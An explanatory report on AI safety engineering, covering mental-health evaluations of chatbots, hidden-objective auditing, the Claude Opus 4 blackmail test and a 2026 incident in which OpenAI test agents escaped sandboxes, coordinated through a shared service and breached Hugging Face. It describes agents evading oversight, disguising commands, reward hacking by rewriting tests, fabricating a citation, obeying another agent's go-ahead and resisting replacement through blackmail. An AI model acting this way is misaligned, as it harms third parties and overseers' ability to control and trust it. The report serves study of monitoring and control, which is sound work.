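To grade thousands of replies, an engineer has to turn an example like this into yes-or-no questions. Does the reply avoid confirming the belief? Does it acknowledge the fear? Does it suggest a person to talk to? Does it avoid adding detail to the delusion? If a model passes each check 95% of the time and the checks are independent, it will pass all four only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The engineer should report the result for each check along with the overall score, because agreeing with a delusion is much worse than failing to suggest a person to talk to.

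Policy staff decide what the product should do when clinical advice alone doesn't settle it. For example, a clinician can identify signs of risk in a message, but policy staff decide how strong those signs must be before ChatGPT shows a helpline. As part of this work, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, to make it more explicit that a model should respect users' real-world relationships and pay attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

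### What the October 2025 results show

OpenAI estimated how common these conversations were and measured the model's answers in three ways. A bad answer here is one that doesn't fully comply with the taxonomy or, in the clinicians' ratings, one that the clinicians considered undesirable.

| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
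| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in bad answers in real traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in bad answers on hard cases, rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Full compliance on hard cases, graded automatically, previous and new GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

A share of 0.15% is 1,500 people in every million weekly users. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change substantially as it improved its methods.

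The clinicians' ratings are the most useful evidence of improvement, although the clinicians came from OpenAI's own network. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found a smaller fall in bad answers than the automated tests did. For psychosis and mania, the clinicians found a fall of 39%, while the automated test found a fall of 89%, from 73% to 8% of answers. Part of the gap may come from the two evaluations using different older models for comparison. The model may also have learned to satisfy the automated grader without improving as much by clinicians' standards, because OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train and grade it.

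The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings. If each rejected about half the answers, Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, well below the 0.84 in the invented crash-diet evaluation. An engineer can't fix this with a better grader, because there is no settled answer for the grader to match. It helps to have several clinicians rate each reply and to report the disputed cases separately, so that a change in how the grader scores those cases doesn't look like a change in safety.

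OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) alongside these results and added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

### Harm that builds over a conversation

Character.AI's users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the platform, according to a filing by state attorneys general that Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) summarises. At one reply a minute, that is 3,600 replies a month. Even if one reply in 10,000 were harmful, an average user would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one in a month.

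The risk also changes as a conversation goes on. Each reply depends on the text before it, so a model that has agreed with a user 80 times may be more likely to agree again. Earlier messages can also change what a request means. Asking for help with a letter to one's family is ordinary on its own, but after an hour of talk about wanting to die, the letter may be a suicide note. A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss this, and one that reads the whole conversation costs more to run.

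To test for it, an engineer can take the first 80 messages of a risky conversation and generate many different next replies. This takes little computing and gives a precise failure rate at that point. But another model wrote the earlier replies, and the conversation might never have reached that point with the new model. Simulating the whole conversation avoids this problem, but it takes far more computing, and the simulated user may gradually stop writing like a real person. It makes sense to run the first test often and the full simulation before a release.

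As one of its first measures, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive chats to its slower reasoning models. In October it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) covers warning signs spread over several chats. A specially trained model writes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use these summaries in a later conversation. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

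In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. These figures don't show how often the model still fails. If they are relative, a 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

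The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary is a new kind of error for engineers to look for, because it could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal because of something they never wrote. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

### Rare cases and private chats

At the rate OpenAI reported, a random sample of a million messages would contain about 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a tenth of the replies to those were bad, the engineer would have about ten bad replies to study. A mitigation that cut the rate by 65% would leave three or four in the next million messages, and chance alone can produce differences nearly that large.

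Engineers therefore use a classifier to find likely cases first, but it also produces false alarms. If it flags 0.15% of all users, and wrongly flags 0.1% of those who show no signs, about two-thirds of the flagged users are false alarms. An engineer who counted every flagged user as a real case would overestimate the number of cases threefold. OpenAI supplements real traffic with tests built from conversations chosen because models tend to fail them. These tests give engineers many more failures to learn from, but their failure rates can't be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

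Sampling more real chats also exposes more people's private conversations to staff. An engineer can have a model read the chats first and report only counts, or remove names and other identifying details before a person sees the text. But in the chats that matter most here, the identifying details may be the ones that explain the danger. Invented conversations avoid the privacy problem but resemble real distress less closely.

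A company can also lose control of the records it keeps for safety. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the original plan for Character.AI's sale included both the chats and the internal risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. Forty-two attorneys general objected. The company later announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The states had also wanted protection for chats that people wrote as minors, which is a wider category because a user who was 16 in 2024 may now have an adult's account.

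Engineers can reduce this risk by deleting the text once someone has labelled it, or by setting an expiry date, as OpenAI does for safety summaries. Once the text is gone, nobody can reproduce the original failure, so the team has to write a good regression test before then.

### Estimating a user's age

The count of over two million minors among Character.AI's American accounts includes only users who gave an age under 18 when they registered. The real number is probably higher, since a child who wants the adult version can enter a false birth year. A company that wants different rules for minors therefore has to estimate ages or ask for proof of age.

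An age estimator is a classifier that could use a user's stated age, writing style or topics of conversation. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are minors, and the estimator correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

A third of the people treated as minors are adults, and 10,000 children still get the adult product. The right threshold depends on what happens to flagged users. If a character only avoids romance with them, the company can accept many false alarms. If they lose the chat altogether, adults need a quick way to appeal, such as showing an identity document, which gives the company additional sensitive data to protect.

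The estimator is hard to train on the ages users enter, because these are wrong in the most important cases, when children claim to be adults. It would learn to classify people who write like those children as adults. The engineer needs a sample of users whose ages have been checked another way, and should look at the errors for 16- and 17-year-olds separately, since they are the hardest to tell from young adults.

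Duffy notes that users and mental health experts have warned of delusions and isolation among adults too. Age limits don't address these problems, so estimating users' ages can't replace work on how the model responds.

### Approval, engagement and the companies' reply

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Kentucky similarly alleges that Character.AI designed products to put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing.

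OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports part of this criticism. The company had added users' approval to the reward, acknowledged that approval can favour agreeable answers, and launched the model because trial users liked it. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). This is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a model worse for its users, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted them to become dependent, which the states would have to show to prove manipulation.

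The difference between approval and engagement also matters to engineers, because a thumbs-up shows what a user thought of one reply and time spent reflects a habit. OpenAI described using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and usage patterns in its A/B tests, but didn't describe training the model to keep people talking.

OpenAI replies that feedback is still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It blames the way the signals combined and what the tests missed. It now trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people, and ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. The Decoder describes this as a shift from the company's earlier push for a more empathetic, human-like ChatGPT. Character.AI has said that it prioritises safety, and it stopped offering open-ended chats to minors, though only after several families had sued.

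Engineers should still use feedback from users, who notice wrong answers that no evaluation covers. The safer course is to use a thumbs-down to find conversations worth investigating, and to give approval little weight as a reward in emotional conversations. Before a launch, the engineer can compare users' ratings with clinicians' ratings of similar replies. If users increasingly prefer replies that clinicians reject, that should count against the new model however well it does in the A/B test. Usage figures need the same caution, because a break reminder that works will reduce time spent. The team has to agree before the test that a drop in usage won't count as a failure.

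## From 2025: alignment research on models that act

A reward for users' approval helped teach GPT-4o to flatter them, which OpenAI had not intended. Alignment researchers study such gaps between what a company meant to train and what the model learned to pursue. They try to find out whether a model has an aim its makers did not intend, how it acquired that aim, and whether the usual tests would reveal it.

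Alignment research became more urgent as companies moved from chatbots to agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or code editor over many steps. An agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than a chatbot, such as deleting files or logging in with someone else's password. The most common fault is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests.

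### The duties in two advertisements

In the Alignment Science advertisement mentioned earlier, Anthropic lists other projects besides attacking its own safety techniques. Engineers write scripts that produce questions to test a model's reasoning in situations that matter for safety. They run experiments that feed into the Responsible Scaling Policy, and they contribute figures and text to papers. They also train several models together to test debate, a method in which two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the more convincing one. Debate might let people supervise a model that knows more than they do. The team also lists AI control, or keeping a system safe even if its alignment has failed, and building AI systems that speed up alignment research.

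OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes four lines of work that fit together as stages. For the test-rewriting agent, an engineer would first build a realistic demonstration in which the agent hides a serious fault in a payment system by changing its tests. This shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. To measure that, the engineer would turn the demonstration into an evaluation with hundreds of programming tasks and count how many times the agent changes the tests. The engineer would then stress test the whole product, including the permissions and filters around the model, with increasingly difficult attacks until something breaks. Finally, the engineer would investigate why a mitigation failed. Perhaps training taught the agent to leave test files alone, and it now changes the program that runs them.

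### Training a model to have a known fault

Methods for detecting hidden aims are hard to check on ordinary models, because nobody knows which models have them. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular fault and see whether the method finds it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model to have a hidden aim. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on made-up documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them and to avoid admitting its aim. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. This indicated that it had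 learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly, as well as the individual habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They searched the data, examined the model's internal activity and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim.

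The result suggests that access matters, but it comes from only four teams. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. The artificial fault may also have been easier to find than a natural one, because the training data contained documents describing it. An engineer who repeats such a study should include models without the fault, to check that the method doesn't detect a hidden aim in those too.

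### Assessing a new model before release

An alignment assessment starts with a model whose faults are unknown. Anthropic points applicants to the May 2025 system card for Claude 4 as an example. The team examined several snapshots of the model, saved at different points in fine-tuning, so that it could still correct any problems it found.

The best-known test gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the new model was more capable and shared Claude's values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail him or accept its replacement. The 84% is therefore a poor guide to how often Claude would threaten a real user,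 but engineers can compare it with later models' results on the same test.

A finding more useful for the release was that early snapshots obeyed system prompts that asked for plainly harmful behaviour, including help planning attacks. The team discovered that it had accidentally left out a dataset meant to prevent this, and later training largely fixed the problem. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had examined an early snapshot and advised Anthropic not to release it.

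This kind of assessment has roughly four steps: engineers search widely for odd behaviour, build a scenario that reproduces it, look for a cause in the training, and test the next snapshot of the model. The search is the hardest step to judge, because finding nothing may only mean that nobody tried the right situation.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Engineers also have to check how an agent reached its answer. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* summarises six misalignment incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, someone asked an unreleased model for the names of lakes above a certain size. The model found the correct answer with a short program, then uploaded a file to the internet without the user's knowledge so that it would have a web page to cite. A grader that checked only the list of lakes, or only whether the answer had a citation, would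 have given it full marks.

The number of agents matters too. Suppose one agent in 10,000 finds a way to leave messages for the others. An evaluation with 500 runs would probably miss this. But if a company launches 20,000 agents with access to the same service, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will do it (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰), and the others can then read what it wrote. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026.

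### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a short code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access, but the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages.

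Agents found that they could leave messages for one another in that service. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet, where they found exposed passwords and access keys. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

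The trouble had started two months earlier, during training.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes in the package service and reached the internet through it | One team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network, which set off a security alert | On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
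| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Rebuilt the service, withdrew the agents' credentials and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Had no chain-of-thought monitoring on these tests |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert, stopped the tests and disclosed the incident |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Staff had seen the message board in time, but the people in charge of the July response did not know about it or understand its significance.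 They therefore dealt only with the broken service and not with the misaligned model.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined neither the board nor the attack.

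Many of those that did had impossible tasks. The flaw they were supposed to exploit didn't allow the attack the task required, which the makers of ExploitGym had not realised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined more often.

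The two reports differ somewhat on the motive for the attack. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked. The agents had read ExploitGym's published paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. This matters to an engineer because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the reason for the attack.

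OpenAI traced the behaviour back to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Reviews of past chains of thought showed that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant in that run, but serious cases, such as passing data, rose sharply, which an engineer tracking only the overall rate would have missed.

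Some agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One stopped because the attack was outside its task, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board. The model could evidently recognise that the attack was outside its task, but it treated another agent's message as permission to continue.

The evidence about tampering is harder to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that no tampering attempt it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The outside team had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing and was not assigned to check the company's claims.

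The outside report is the better evidence on the agents' motives, since its authors read about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning and had less reason to protect OpenAI. But they spent only six days at the company and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their assignment did not cover the earlier training or OpenAI's handling of the warnings, so the company is the main source on both. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use.

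### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributed the pause to the incident and to early evidence that another model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Some of the changes below would probably have happened anyway.

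OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that score both how an agent did a task and whether it succeeded. These reward an agent for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also building training environments in which agents learn to distrust instructions from other agents, and to stay within their original permissions when they find a password or a new tool. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines also have people and AI agents check the training data, and require storage that prevents anyone from editing transcripts later.

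Monitoring now works in layers. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to reviewer models, which check the agent's reasoning and use of tools. Investigating agents can then read the whole transcript. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Anthropic's least compute-intensive weapons classifier uses far less, but it doesn't have to reconstruct what an agent did over hundreds of steps.

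To isolate untrusted code, OpenAI put it into stricter virtual machines and added independent barriers between them and the network. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape so engineers can close the gaps the models find.

OpenAI replayed the July activity through the expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve how its monitors recognise such behaviour.

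An incident on 20 September was a fairer test. A model in training used a mistake in the network settings to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The isolation had failed again, but this time staff found out during the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

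OpenAI has also given METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment evaluations. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

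### From an incident to a training signal

OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is a job dedicated to this kind of repair. The duties include combing through incidents and building systems that "turn real failures into repeatable safety signals". The team also develops oversight, such as a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out.

For the July incident, an engineer could begin with the impossible tasks. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct flag and 0 for anything else, and cheating produces a flag 5% of the time. On an impossible task, cheating then earns 0.05 on average and stopping earns nothing, so training favours cheating even though it rarely works. Now suppose a new grader gives 0.3 for correctly reporting that a task is broken, and −1 whenever it detects cheating, which it does 80% of the time. Cheating now earns

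0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.79

and stopping is much the better choice.

The new reward can cause a different problem. If an agent solves a hard task in 20% of honest attempts, trying earns an average reward of 0.2. A grader that gave 0.3 for every claim that a task was impossible would teach the agent to give up, much as early harmlessness training taught chatbots to refuse. The grader should reward such claims only when the task really is broken, so someone has to check whether it is. This is difficult for the 198 unsolved tasks, because a task that no model has solved may be impossible or merely very hard.

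To build the evaluation, the engineer would recreate the setting with impossible tasks and a shared service, and count how often agents leave their permitted area. As with fixes for jailbreaks, the engineer should keep some versions out of training, and use a different service in those. OpenAI built such an evaluation after the incident. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is a large effect for an easy change, but it comes from the company's own test of a failure it already knew about.

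Using a failure as a training signal can also damage the monitoring that found it. Investigators understood the incident largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing. In its September guidelines, OpenAI therefore repeats its rule that automated graders should not see chains of thought. Engineers can use the reasoning to find a failure, but the reward should depend on the agent's actions.

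### Current faults or future systems

Agent Safety starts from failures that have already happened. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah leads, prefers to work on problems that much more capable systems would pose. The team writes in its hiring post that it expects much of the work on current models not to carry over to the systems that pose significant risks. It typically has in mind AI that reasons at roughly human level but greatly speeds up progress because of other advantages, such as speed. One of its projects is honeypot evaluations, which test whether a model misbehaves when given a tempting chance. The team doubts that these matter much for today's models, but thinks they may for the next ones.

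The team admits that this preference has probably made it late to useful work on present systems, such as research inspired by the persona selection model. This is the idea that post-training picks out one of the many characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining.

Engineers who study current faults can check their work by reproducing a failure, changing the training and counting how often the failure happens again. Research on future models lacks this check, and a wrong guess about how those models will work can waste years. Broken tasks, a shared service and a reward for cheating were enough to cause the July incident without any new kind of AI, and engineers could have fixed all three beforehand.

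But a fix for one incident may not stay useful for long. OpenAI expects that future incidents may not resemble this one, and its monitoring relies partly on models that reason in readable text. Google DeepMind's team is preparing for models whose reasoning people can no longer monitor this way. If a company starts that research only after such a model causes an incident, it may not be able to work out what happened.

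The choice also depends on what a company already runs. Where agents have access to code, credentials or the internet, repairing known faults should come first, because the next failure could happen this week. Engineers can favour repairs that would still help with a stronger model. Network limits that don't depend on the model's good behaviour, or a reward for reporting a broken task, could remain useful after a ban on one message board has stopped working. Google DeepMind's team is moving closer to current products and expects to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice. It thinks safety will soon depend on its control measures.

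## The working week in 2026, and how it differs from a scientist's or a software engineer's

Google DeepMind and its competitors do not publish how their safety staff spend their hours. The most detailed personal accounts date from before coding agents were common. The newer evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which has surveyed its staff and analysed its own records. These sources give a good idea of which tasks fill the week, but not of how long each one takes.

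### What staff have said about their time

Around 2022, William Saunders, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told an interviewer that the company held meetings three days a week and tried to avoid them on the other two. He began the day by checking messages about how projects were going and commenting where he had an idea. On meeting days he usually had one or two meetings, often about which experiment to run next or whether some code needed reorganising. Some of his experiments needed new data from contractors, so he built the interface they worked in and watched for any who had misunderstood the task. For others he already had the data and adjusted the algorithm and its settings to get better results.

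Ramana Kumar of DeepMind usually worked from ten until six. He spent about half his time reading, coding, debugging, making figures and writing, alone or with one close colleague. He spent the other half in larger groups, discussing research priorities, projects and papers. Another researcher interviewed at the time said a day of experimental work involved about six hours of coding, one of reading and one or two of conversation.

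Ethan Perez, first author of DeepMind's 2022 paper on automated attacks, said that choosing a project took about a month, getting it to work took one to six months, and running the final experiments and writing the paper took another month. He liked to write something during the day, run it overnight and look at the results in the morning. Saunders's least favourite part was being stuck on a project and worrying that it would go nowhere.

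The interviewers spoke to only ten people, who were not a random sample, and several of them worked at universities or small research organisations. The coding hours they reported are also out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). Of those surveyed, 55% used Claude daily for debugging, 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for building new features. These figures cover the whole company and measure how often people used Claude for each task, not how long they spent on it.

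In Anthropic's usage records, front-end development (building the pages and charts that people look at) made up 7.5% of the Alignment & Safety team's use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. That was the highest share of any team. Much of this work was visualising data, which makes sense for people who spend a lot of time examining how a model behaved.

### A reconstructed week

The project, events and hours in the week below are invented, but the kinds of task come from these accounts, job advertisements and the companies' published work.

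The engineer works on a companion character that handles questions about dieting well in short chats and badly in long ones. In a test of 600 conversations of 100 messages each, the character gave dangerous advice in 48 (8%). The team has since retrained it on examples of long conversations and wants to know whether the retraining worked.

On Monday morning, the results of the weekend's run show a failure rate of 1%. The rate has fallen much further than the engineer expected, so they read 40 of the transcripts. In several, the character has forgotten the user's name, given in the third message. At the team meeting after lunch, the engineer says the result is suspect and asks colleagues not to use it yet.

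The engineer spends Tuesday debugging. A coding agent searches the evaluation's code and finds that, since a recent change, it has sent the model only the last 20 messages, so the test has been measuring short conversations. The engineer asks the agent to fix this and to add a check that the model can recall the user's name. The agent's first attempt passes the check by copying the name into the system prompt. The engineer notices this while reviewing the code, rejects it and starts a corrected run in the evening.

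By Wednesday there are 30 failures in 600 conversations, or 5%. The retraining has probably helped, but far less than it seemed to have on Monday. Three agents sort the failures by topic, type of character and the point where the advice became dangerous, while the engineer reads all 30. In 18 of them, the user had claimed that a doctor approved the diet. The engineer calls a clinician to ask how the character should respond to that claim.

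On Thursday the engineer plans an experiment with pairs of conversations that differ only in whether they mention a doctor. Then another team asks the engineer to run the diet tests on a new system prompt it wants to release on Monday. The tests finish within an hour, but the engineer and a policy specialist spend the rest of the afternoon on two borderline replies.

On Friday the engineer reviews a colleague's code, goes to a reading group and writes a two-page note on the 5% result. The note also lists three earlier results that the 20-message bug may have spoiled. Before leaving, they start the doctor experiment so it can run over the weekend.

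| Activity | Invented hours | Evidence that it belongs in the week |
|---|---|---|
| Directing coding agents and reviewing their code | 9 | Anthropic's staff interviews and figures on its code |
| Reading transcripts and results | 7 | Published studies and incident reports, which don't give hours |
| Meetings and conversations | 7 | The 2022 interviews, where estimates ran from an hour a day to about half the week |
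| Debugging | 6 | Anthropic's 2025 survey |
| Designing experiments | 4 | Job advertisements |
| Writing up | 4 | The 2022 interviews and job advertisements |
| Launch requests | 2 | Companies' accounts of testing before release |
| Reading papers | 1 | The 2022 interviews |

The figure for launch work is the least reliable, because the amount varies with the release schedule. Launch work could fill the whole week shortly before a major release, and an engineer on a long research project might have none for months.

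### What coding agents have changed

In 2022 the engineer would have typed most of that week's code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged that May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. The company thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller.

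Faster coding alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold gain. If coding takes up a share f of the week and becomes s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole week's work speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes 60% of the week and becomes eight times as fast, the week's work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 2.1. Even instant coding would raise that only to 2.5. For a factor of 4, at least three-quarters of the week's work would have to become almost instant. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or agents also saved them a lot of time on debugging, analysis and running experiments. Both explanations are plausible. In its 2025 study, Anthropic acknowledged that METR had found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them with code they knew well.

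In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic staff said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it. They delegated tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept most design decisions. One person estimated that more than 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code. Some people spent longer on a task when they used Claude, because they had to clean up code they hadn't written. Anthropic warned that the survey was not anonymous and that keen users may have been more likely to reply.

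A year later the company reported much more delegation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. This means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages. The estimate covers all of the company's AI research, so the share for safety engineers could differ.

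Reading transcripts has changed too, because there are far too many for people to read. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

An engineer who relies on such a system has to check what it discards. If they read 200 discarded transcripts at random and find nothing serious, up to about 3/200, or 1.5%, of all discarded transcripts could still be serious, at the usual 95% confidence level. With nearly 100,000 discarded each week, that would be up to about 1,500 missed cases a week. Reading more transcripts lowers this limit slowly, so the engineer could also plant some known bad transcripts and count how many reach a person.

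Delegating work to agents may erode the skills that engineers need to supervise them. Several of the staff Anthropic interviewed in 2025 worried about this, and some occasionally solved problems without Claude to stay in practice. Junior staff may find supervising agents harder because they have had less time to learn what good code looks like. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to them with fewer questions, but thought those colleagues were getting better answers and learning faster. About half the interviewees said their collaboration with colleagues hadn't changed.

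### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes away safety failures with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed in August with a larger test, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models. The faults included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks.

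For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. Each one proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A monitoring model read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate program scored the results, and the automated researchers shared them on a forum so they could build on one another's work.

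Three to five benchmarks (public tests) measured each fault. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the training closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), so a method can't do well by fixing two tests and neglecting the third. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. The team also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

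For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It is less clear how much the methods would reduce harm to users, but the gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times as large and in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that looks for misbehaviour in simulated conversations. Anthropic reports in its summary that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

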